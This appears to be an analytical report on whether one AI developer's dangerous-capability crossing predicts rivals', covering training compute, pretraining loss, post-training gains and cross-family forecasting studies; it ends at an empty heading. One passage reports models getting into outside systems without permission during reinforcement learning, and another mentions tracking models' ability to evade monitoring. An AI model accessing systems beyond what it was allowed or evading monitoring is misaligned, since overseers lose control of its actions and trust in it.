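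DeepSeek's low factor may also come partly from how the researchers counted compute. They put its V3 model at 10^25.8 operations, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion of V3's parameters. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of the network for each token, about 37 billion parameters. Counting only those gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, eighteen times less, and would make DeepSeek look much more efficient. A regulator also has to decide which parameters to count before it can say which runs have "similar" compute.

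The sample also leans towards small models. The leaderboard includes 770 models derived from 211 base models, so many share a base model. Mertens and colleagues found weak signs that developers of smaller models are more efficient, but the relation was not statistically significant. They left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The results therefore provide little evidence about gains from reinforcement learning, which later frontier models rely on heavily.

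Training compute can also understate what a small model can do. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Of the major developers' models, Nvidia's Minitron 4B needed the least, at 10^21.4 operations. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original, so this figure leaves out most of the compute behind it. A halt that counts only the latest training run would treat such a model as far less capable than it is.

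### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

An efficient developer's advantage may change with scale, which would make measurements on small models a less reliable guide to frontier runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little, or even do harm, at small scale and become more valuable as compute grows. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

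An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, which left most of the estimated progress unexplained.

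Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of scales. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in its newsletter that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. By extending such trends to larger runs, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Close to 90% of that gain, measured in logarithms, came from innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

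Epoch AI points out that the estimates extrapolate a long way, to 10^23 operations from experiments that stopped at 10^18, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. Today's frontier runs are hundreds or thousands of times larger than that 10^23. The experiments also tested only algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that better training data accounts for much of the measured progress, partly because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

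For a halt, it matters a great deal whether rivals share these innovations. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues explain comes from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. Leading developers have long known about both. To the extent that efficiency comes from such shared techniques, companies working at the same scale benefit equally, so one company's crossing is better evidence about the others. A secret technique whose benefit grows with scale would make it weaker evidence. In Davidson's example, two companies would look almost equally efficient on small models while their frontier runs differed in efficiency by a factor of nearly four. A regulator could not detect that gap by comparing their small public models or by asking each for a small pilot run.

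Small runs are also less worrying if the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, because a developer with little compute cannot get the full benefit by copying them. This is a reason to limit a halt to large runs, although distillation, the kind of imitation Nvidia used for Minitron, weakens the argument.

The pace of progress gives a rough independent check on the gaps between leading companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A company whose methods were three months behind would then need 1.8 times as much compute as the leader, or between 1.2 and 2.7 times at the ends of the range. That gap is smaller than some of those in the table, and would make the inference from one leading company to another fairly strong. But the calculation assumes that every company follows the same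 path a few months apart, and published estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

### Frontier Claude models below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that some models used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the total covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and other post-training.

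Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's history of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he explained that better algorithms have contributed so much in recent years that total training compute has become a poor measure of capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

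New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's SB 53. A halt using that threshold would have missed most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers since June, and McCandlish accepts that the lower threshold might affect his company more than most. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. It has a commercial interest in being thought efficient, but McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the compute figure also hurts it competitively.

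Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" still allows Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, to have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the models most likely to cross a trigger first could still be above the threshold. Nesov also guesses that training methods new in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer with the new methods could then match it with 10^26, and a fixed threshold would have lost its margin within a year.

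Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. So an informed outsider appears to have been off by a factor of three or more, even though the public had been using the models for months. A regulator without access to company records could make the same mistake and treat two training runs as similar when their compute differs by as much as the efficiency gap the regulator is trying to allow for.

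Lowering the compute threshold covers more efficient developers, but it also covers more harmless runs by less efficient ones. Suppose an Anthropic model only just reaches a trigger with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a rival would need three times as much compute, or 2.4 × 10^26 operations, to reach the same point. A halt on runs of 10^26 or more would miss the Anthropic model. Lowering the limit to 8 × 10^25 would cover it, but would also stop the rival's runs between 8 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26, all of which would fall short of the trigger. Since no single limit suits both companies, a regulator could set a different one for each developer, but it would first have to know how efficient each one is.

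### Companies improving at different speeds

Efficiency gaps also change when one company starts to improve faster than another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October, interviewing staff and reviewing internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

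The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's internal capability index. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

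*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic's compute efficiency has been improving at an increasing rate, and a comparison of efficiency made a year ago would now be out of date. Suppose that index scores track the logarithm of effective compute, and that effective compute at two equally advanced companies had been growing tenfold a year. If one company then doubled the pace of its index gains, its effective compute would grow a hundredfold a year, and would be about three times the other's after six months and ten times after a year.

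Anthropic's main rivals seem to be speeding up as well. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (summarised in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If rivals keep pace, the gaps between them and Anthropic will widen more slowly than in the example, or not at all.

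The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a running page of comments titled *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times. If so, a company that has not yet adopted it may be well behind at equal compute and then catch up quickly. Its efficiency gap would be a reason to expect it to cross the danger threshold later, but a poor reason to assume it never will.

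Despite these changes of pace, the companies' scores were still not far apart in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon at 166 on the public index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. But companies can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute, and developers usually keep the figures for individual models secret. If Google used more compute than Anthropic to reach 166, Anthropic would probably get further with the same amount. A model crossing the threshold at Google would then be stronger evidence that an Anthropic model trained with equal compute had also crossed it than the matching scores suggest, while a crossing at Anthropic would be weaker evidence about a Google model.

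## How much capability is added after pretraining?

Developers can add as much capability after pretraining as the field gains in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the public index, Epoch AI found that the best scores had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. A regulator could therefore misjudge which of two companies has the dangerous model, even with complete information about their pretraining.

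### What developers do with a pretrained model

A pretrained model often has abilities that it rarely shows. For example, a model that solves a certain kind of programming problem once in fifty attempts may solve it most of the time after enough reinforcement learning on such problems. The same training can also teach a model to write out long chains of intermediate steps and backtrack when one fails, which is the main difference between o1 and GPT-4o.

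Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the model's attempts. A company that has built thousands of practice networks for its model to attack will probably improve the model's cybersecurity skills more than a rival that uses the same compute on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning can also teach a procedure directly, through examples written by experts or a stronger model.

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs its code and returns the results. A model that can run an exploit, read the error message and try again will get further than the same model in a chat window.

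Users can also increase a model's capability by using more compute when they run it, letting it reason for longer or try more often. Training compute does not include this additional compute. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The extra attempts only help if someone can recognise a success, which is easy for an exploit that either works or doesn't, but hard for a laboratory protocol whose flaw may take weeks to show.

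### Pachocki's loss figures

Pachocki, who on 22 November 2026 published an argument for using loss as a common measure, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Loss has a clear advantage over training compute for comparing developers because it already reflects how efficiently a company pretrains.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigns to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means that it is 47%.

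OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another rapid series of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. Aubard notes in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation and that Pachocki doesn't know which abilities would appear there.

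A company may reach this range soon. In the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found, OpenAI's loss went from falling about 0.022 a year to falling about 0.156 a year in February 2026. At the newer rate, a company would get from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in roughly five or six months, compared with about three years at the older rate.

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until it had shown concrete progress in understanding and monitoring what its models do. He proposes a way to set the limits, but there are no agreed numbers, and no group of companies has adopted such limits. He also concedes that loss doesn't capture gains from reasoning at the time of use, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach on this text.

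His levels describe capabilities after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. At best, a regulator could compare an untested run with tested models that have similar losses and post-training.

OpenAI's history shows why the post-training has to be similar too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was therefore added after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

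That flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and an uncorrected comparison would hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. But only a large error would overturn the conclusion that GPT-5.2 owes most of its advantage over GPT-4 to training after pretraining.

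### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why he wouldn't rely on loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be right after pretraining. The table takes his examples from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese site whose articles Claude writes.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
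|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal across the three Sonnets | 140 |

The scores are Anthropic's own, but they are close to the public ones where both exist. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1.

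GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a limit on loss. It predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and since neither is a reasoning model, GPT-4.5's lower loss probably explains much of the difference. Applying o3's post-training to GPT-4.5's pretrained network would presumably have produced a model stronger than either. A halt on new pretraining runs alone would still let companies do this with networks they already have.

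The three Sonnets show a smaller gain of ten points in about eight months, mostly between 3.6 and 3.7, without much change in loss. On METR's graph of Anthropic's scores, two unreleased versions have the same dates as public models, which *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) takes to mean that each pair shares its pretraining. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Models with the same pretraining therefore seem able to differ by anything from under 2 points to the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

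Kaplan objects that a limit on loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. He also argues that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they arrange training or format the test, and that a limit would push companies to seek gains from reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. There is some support for this last worry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning after their models got into outside systems without permission.

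Kaplan would track a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other companies, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and writes that there is no firm science of alignment yet.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had also asked for limits based on more than loss. But Kaplan's list is much harder to use for judging a rival's untested run, because general capability and evasion depend on training that may not have happened yet. A developer can calculate loss as soon as it has a pretrained network.

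### How well loss predicts capability across developers

Kaplan chose his examples to make a point, so they don't show how often loss is misleading. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is more systematic. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to one trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained network behind each one, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from that loss and the model's release date.

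At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvements outside pretraining accounted for about half the pace of progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result holds for closed models. He is unsure that it does, especially if a limit left companies with no other way to improve.

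Ivanov also found that loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores across models from different developers, which matters more for inference between companies than his first number. Mertens and colleagues' study of training compute left about 39% of the variation unexplained among major developers' larger models, even after allowing for the developer. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different tests and Ivanov had only 19 models spread over a very wide range of sizes. But it suggests that a regulator would learn more about an untested run from its loss than from its compute.

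Every model in Ivanov's sample is a reasoning model, so the sample also leaves out the largest difference in Kaplan's table. Six months' difference in post-training might be worth three or four points among companies using the same broad method, but the difference between a company that has adopted reasoning and one that hasn't could be 15 points or more. A regulator would need to know which of these situations applies before inferring anything from a rival's loss.

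### Why the companies' losses are not on one scale

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code. Code full of repeated boilerplate is easier to predict than dense, unusual code, so the same model could have a loss of 0.7 on one company's test and 0.9 on the other's. According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that outsiders can compare how steeply the two companies' loss curves fall, but not the loss values themselves.

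Tokenizers add a further distortion. Loss is an average per token, and a model that cuts the same text into more pieces makes more predictions, each of them easier. Taylor and McCoy measured this on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer used by the Mixtral models produced 328,704 tokens where Llama 3's produced 288,768, or 13.8% more. To put two models on the same footing, they spread the total loss over the same number of tokens:

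corrected log-perplexity = measured log-perplexity × (model's token count ÷ reference token count)

Before the correction, Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10 and looked better than Google's Gemma 3 27B at 4.74. The correction raised Mixtral's perplexity to 4.99 and Gemma's to 4.90, reversing their order. On OpenAI's scale, a 13.8% shift at a loss of 0.90 would be about 0.12, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even a 3.5% shift, which Taylor and McCoy found for Alibaba's Qwen models, would be about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

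The date when a company's progress speeds up is safer to compare than the slope of its loss curve in points per year, and both are safer than the level of loss. If a company keeps the same tokenizer and test text, a different tokenizer would have multiplied its whole curve by a constant, leaving any bend on the same date. A change of test text matters more, because some text has more predictable structure left for a better model to learn.

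A common test set would fix much of this. If a trusted body held text that no developer had trained on, and calculated loss per character instead of per token, a loss of 0.76 would mean the same thing at every company. The choice of text might not matter much. Ord criticised OpenAI for testing only on code, since recent models train more heavily on it, but Ivanov got much the same result with code, web text and a miscellaneous mix.

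No test set would reveal what a company adds after pretraining, so GPT-4o and o1 would still tie. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that loss also mixes up how often a model is right with how confident it is. The paper analyses a model that chooses between two answers with constant confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c). A model that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.47. A model that is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence has a lower loss, 0.42, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

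Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind also prove a stronger result for a common type of Transformer. If the model can copy some endless string of bits with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its loss on them approaches zero, because one wrong bit barely affects the average over a long string. The task is contrived, and the result doesn't undermine loss as a rough guide to general ability. It is more of a concern for dangerous capabilities, where success can depend on a few critical steps in a long procedure.

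### A training method that reached two leaders a year apart

Because post-training adds so much capability, when a company adopts a new method can matter more than how much compute it has. If nostalgebraist is right about the accelerations at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, the two companies adopted large-scale reasoning training about a year apart. The overall frontier sped up in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year.

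The exact dates are uncertain. One Epoch AI analysis dates the field's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, 13 months after those models came out.

Anthropic was less than 13 months behind in capability, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out two months after the full version of o1, scored only 2.5 points less. It could already reason at length before answering, so if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was late only in using this training at large scale. OpenAI's o3 then widened the gap to nine points in April 2025. If some danger had begun at a score of 145, o3 would have crossed that threshold that month and Anthropic's best public model would not have, even though both companies were among the leaders and knew about reasoning models.

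METR's rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that AI is helping with the research, but that can't explain why OpenAI sped up in 2024, when coding agents were still poor. Nostalgebraist finds it suspicious that each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and that the frontier never sped up a second time to four times its original pace.

OpenAI's loss data are some evidence against explaining the acceleration by reinforcement learning alone. Its pretraining began to improve much faster in February 2026, and reinforcement learning cannot lower the loss of a network that hasn't been through it yet. So OpenAI has had a second acceleration from some other source, which could be AI assistance, more compute or better data. For Anthropic, dprkay suggests that the larger Mythos model produced a jump, and that progress then continued at 1.63 times the earlier rate because staff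 were using Mythos internally. This fits the published scores quite well, but so do the other explanations, and Anthropic has withheld most of the data that could distinguish between them.

The explanations have different consequences for a halt. If Anthropic was only late to large-scale reinforcement learning, another latecomer could catch up in the same way, perhaps without a new pretraining run. If AI assistance is the cause, the company with the best internal model improves fastest, and as its lead grows, its crossing a danger threshold becomes weaker evidence about other developers' models. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's post mentions an internal model with a score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. At Anthropic's recent pace, that gap is about three months of progress, which a comparison of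 public models would miss.

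## Can one developer's model scores be predicted from other developers' models?

A developer's model scores can be predicted only roughly from other developers' models if nobody has tested any of that developer's models. The prediction improves with scores from a smaller model built in the same way, and usually improves further with the target model's own results on other tests. Nearly all the published successful predictions use one or the other kind of data, so they give limited support to inferring an untested model's danger from another company's model crossing a danger threshold.

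### A few abilities behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, so a few numbers can summarize many scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) builds a forecasting method on this pattern. It uses eight benchmark scores for each of 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe and differ mainly in size, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Three weighted combinations of the scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

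The method has three equations. S is a model's short list of abilities, C is its training compute, and the dot means a weighted sum:

score on benchmark i = γᵢ · S

S = θ × log(C) + ν

log-odds of failing a new task = β · S + α

In the first equation, each benchmark mixes the abilities in proportions (γᵢ) that are the same for every developer. In the second, abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, but each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν. The third predicts performance on another task from these abilities, with the same β and α for every developer. How efficiently a family converts compute into ability therefore appears only in the second equation, and an outsider can't determine θ and ν for a family that nobody has tested. The line fits well within the families that Ruan and colleagues examined, where compute explained more than 90% of the variation in general ability.

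To test the third equation, they fitted it on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. Other researchers had called some of the tasks emergent, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, because small models fail them almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. The forecasts followed the real scores closely on most of these tasks. The team published the formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results on the emergent tasks. In a separate test on agent benchmarks, they predicted GPT-4's performance from much weaker models.

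These results are impressive, but every forecast started from the large model's own scores on standard benchmarks. When Ruan and colleagues used training compute instead, their forecasts of the emergent tasks were much worse, and in July 2024 they revised the paper to clarify that its predictions did not come from compute. They also split the models by size, so the fitting data could include smaller models from the same family as the large ones in the test set. The method would suit a regulator who has a rival model's ordinary scores and lacks only its result on a danger test, but a regulator who knows only the compute could not get past the second equation.

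### What one small model adds

Estimating the slope for a single model family takes more models than most developers release. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from compute within one family usually required at least five models. Even then, forecasts for each of the two families they tried were accurate on one task and poor on another.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this requirement to a single model by assuming that all families share the same slopes. In their method, a model with s parameters and t training tokens has a skill level of

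skill = α + β₁ log(s) + β₂ log(t) + β₃ log(s) log(t)

Only α, the family's efficiency at that skill, differs between families. A forecaster can find α from one tested model by taking the skill it showed and subtracting the skill that its size and training data would predict. The same α then applies to a larger model in that family, even one the developer has not trained yet.

Maia Polo and colleagues tried this on 12 benchmarks, with data from 30 families. They hid all but the smallest model in each test family and predicted the hidden models' scores. Sloth's average errors were competitive with those of the alternatives they tried. They also tested a version in which every family has the same α, so the forecast needs no data from the target family. It did about as well on some benchmarks, but they still say Sloth's main limitation is that it usually needs at least one model from the family.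 Even the shared version had an easier task than a regulator would, because the fitting data included the test family's smallest model and could include older generations from the same developer.

Some skills depend less on the developer than others. In one study, common-sense knowledge depended strongly on model size and training tokens, while reasoning and instruction-following seemed to depend more on other features of the model family. Compute may therefore predict a rival model's common-sense knowledge better than its reasoning.

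Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, address the case where the family is unknown. They treat each family's efficiency as a random draw from a bell curve whose width they estimate from other families. Scores from the target family narrow the range of plausible values, and without them the forecaster has to use the whole curve.

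That curve is wide. Cai and colleagues fitted it to 285 models from 170 families and found that four skills were enough. They measure each skill in units of the standard deviation of family efficiency. By their published slopes, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens would gain 1.2 to 1.5 units from ten times as much compute, split evenly between size and data. One standard deviation of efficiency is therefore equivalent to roughly 4.5 to 7 times as much compute, depending on the skill. The difference between two unknown families has a standard deviation √2 times as large, equivalent to about 8 to 15 times as much compute.

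Those figures probably overstate the differences between leading companies, since most of the 170 families come from smaller developers or are fine-tuned versions of someone else's model. The curve also has the same average for a family from 2022 as for one from 2026, so a forecaster who draws a new developer's efficiency from it would ignore years of improvement in methods and probably underestimate that developer's model.

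Cai and colleagues checked their forecasts by withholding models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B and calculating ranges that should contain the true score 95% of the time. Nearly all the ranges contained it. But every withheld model had a smaller relative in the fitting data, so the check does not cover models without one, for which the whole bell curve remains. The ranges were also wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps. Most of that width came from variation the method can't explain, so more data of the same kind would not narrow the ranges much.

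The two teams share members and used much the same data, yet they reach different conclusions about mathematics. In Sloth, the reasoning skill, which covers mathematics and logic puzzles, depends mainly on the number of parameters. Cai and colleagues find that mathematical skill depends more on the number of training tokens. Sloth's inclusion of logic puzzles may explain the difference. Under either finding, two runs with equal compute can differ in skill because one developer trained a larger model on less text.

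### Borrowing part of a loss curve

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tried a similar shortcut for pretraining loss. They collected data on 485 models from more than 40 families and used a common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

loss = e^E + e^A / N^a + e^B / D^b

The first term is a floor specific to each model family, and the others shrink as the model and its training data grow. All five constants differ between families, often by a lot. But Choshen and colleagues found that they could take A and a, which govern the effect of model size, from an earlier study of other models and estimate the other three from a single training run in the new family.

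For OLMo, an open family, versions of a one-billion-parameter model saved during training predicted the loss of the seven-billion-parameter model to within 1%. The same approach failed for OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. The forecast was off by 37% when it started from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, by 25% from one with 13 billion, and by 15% from one with 30 billion. One run plus borrowed constants is therefore sometimes enough for an accurate forecast, but a regulator would not know beforehand whether it is enough for a new family.

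Even a successful forecast may be too imprecise to tell two models apart. Choshen and colleagues regard an error of about 4% as the best one can usually expect, partly because retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. On OpenAI's scale, a 4% error on a loss of 0.9 is 0.036, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

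The public index that supplied many of the scores in earlier sections uses a single ability. Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 140 should score 38% and one at 150 should score 62%. A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and steepness (k) that best reproduce a large table of published scores. The table has many gaps because developers report different benchmarks, but enough models share some benchmarks to link the rest. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can therefore be compared on the same scale with a new one tested only on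 hard benchmarks. The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or the size of a point, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Other developers' models help establish how hard each benchmark is, but the index estimates a model's capability from that model's own scores. Training compute is not in the formula. The index can therefore show that two tested models are about equally capable, and it can predict how either would do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, but it gives no capability estimate for an untested training run. A forecaster would have to add an assumption to get one, such as that the developer will stay on its past trend or match a rival with similar compute.

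### Leaving out a whole developer

A fairer test would hide everything a developer has released and predict its scores from everyone else's. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, came closer to this than the other studies. The paper covers 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026, and uses two scores for each. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond is a hard subset of the GPQA science questions. The best straight line through the data was

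GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

For each of the four developers with enough models, Amin then refitted the line on the other developers' models and used it to predict that developer's science scores. The average error was 9.2 points. But the line uses a model's coding score, not its compute, to predict its science score, so it works only for models that somebody has already tested.

The coding scores also contribute very little. The last column of this table, calculated from Amin's published scores, shows the result of ignoring coding and guessing the average science score of the other developers' models.

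| Developer left out | Models | Average error using coding scores | Average error using the other developers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Google | 5 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 12.4 | 14.1 |

The crude guess is off by 10.5 points on average, so the method improves on it by just over one point. The method is less accurate than the crude guess for DeepSeek.

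The design also uses data that a regulator making a forecast would not have. The line that predicts a 2024 model is fitted partly to other companies' models from 2026. Both scores rose over those two years, so part of the link between them may just reflect the date. Companies reported most of the scores themselves, and not always under the same conditions. For example, GPT-5.4 appears twice with the same coding score, but its science score is 84.2 at standard effort and 92.0 when it uses more compute to answer.

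Amin also reports that five models released after the data were collected all fell within the expected range. That range extends 16.2 points on either side of the prediction, so for a model with a coding score of 80, the range is 71 to above 100. One of the five, GLM-5.1, has the same two scores as GLM-5, which was in the original data.

A regulator therefore can't use the nine-point figure to estimate the error for a model with no scores. The study is better evidence that developers' strengths differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 79.6 and 80.6 on coding, but Gemini is 20 points ahead on science. Different test conditions may account for some of that gap. If the rest is real, a model crossing a danger threshold in one field could be a poor guide to a rival's ability in another.

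### A worked prediction

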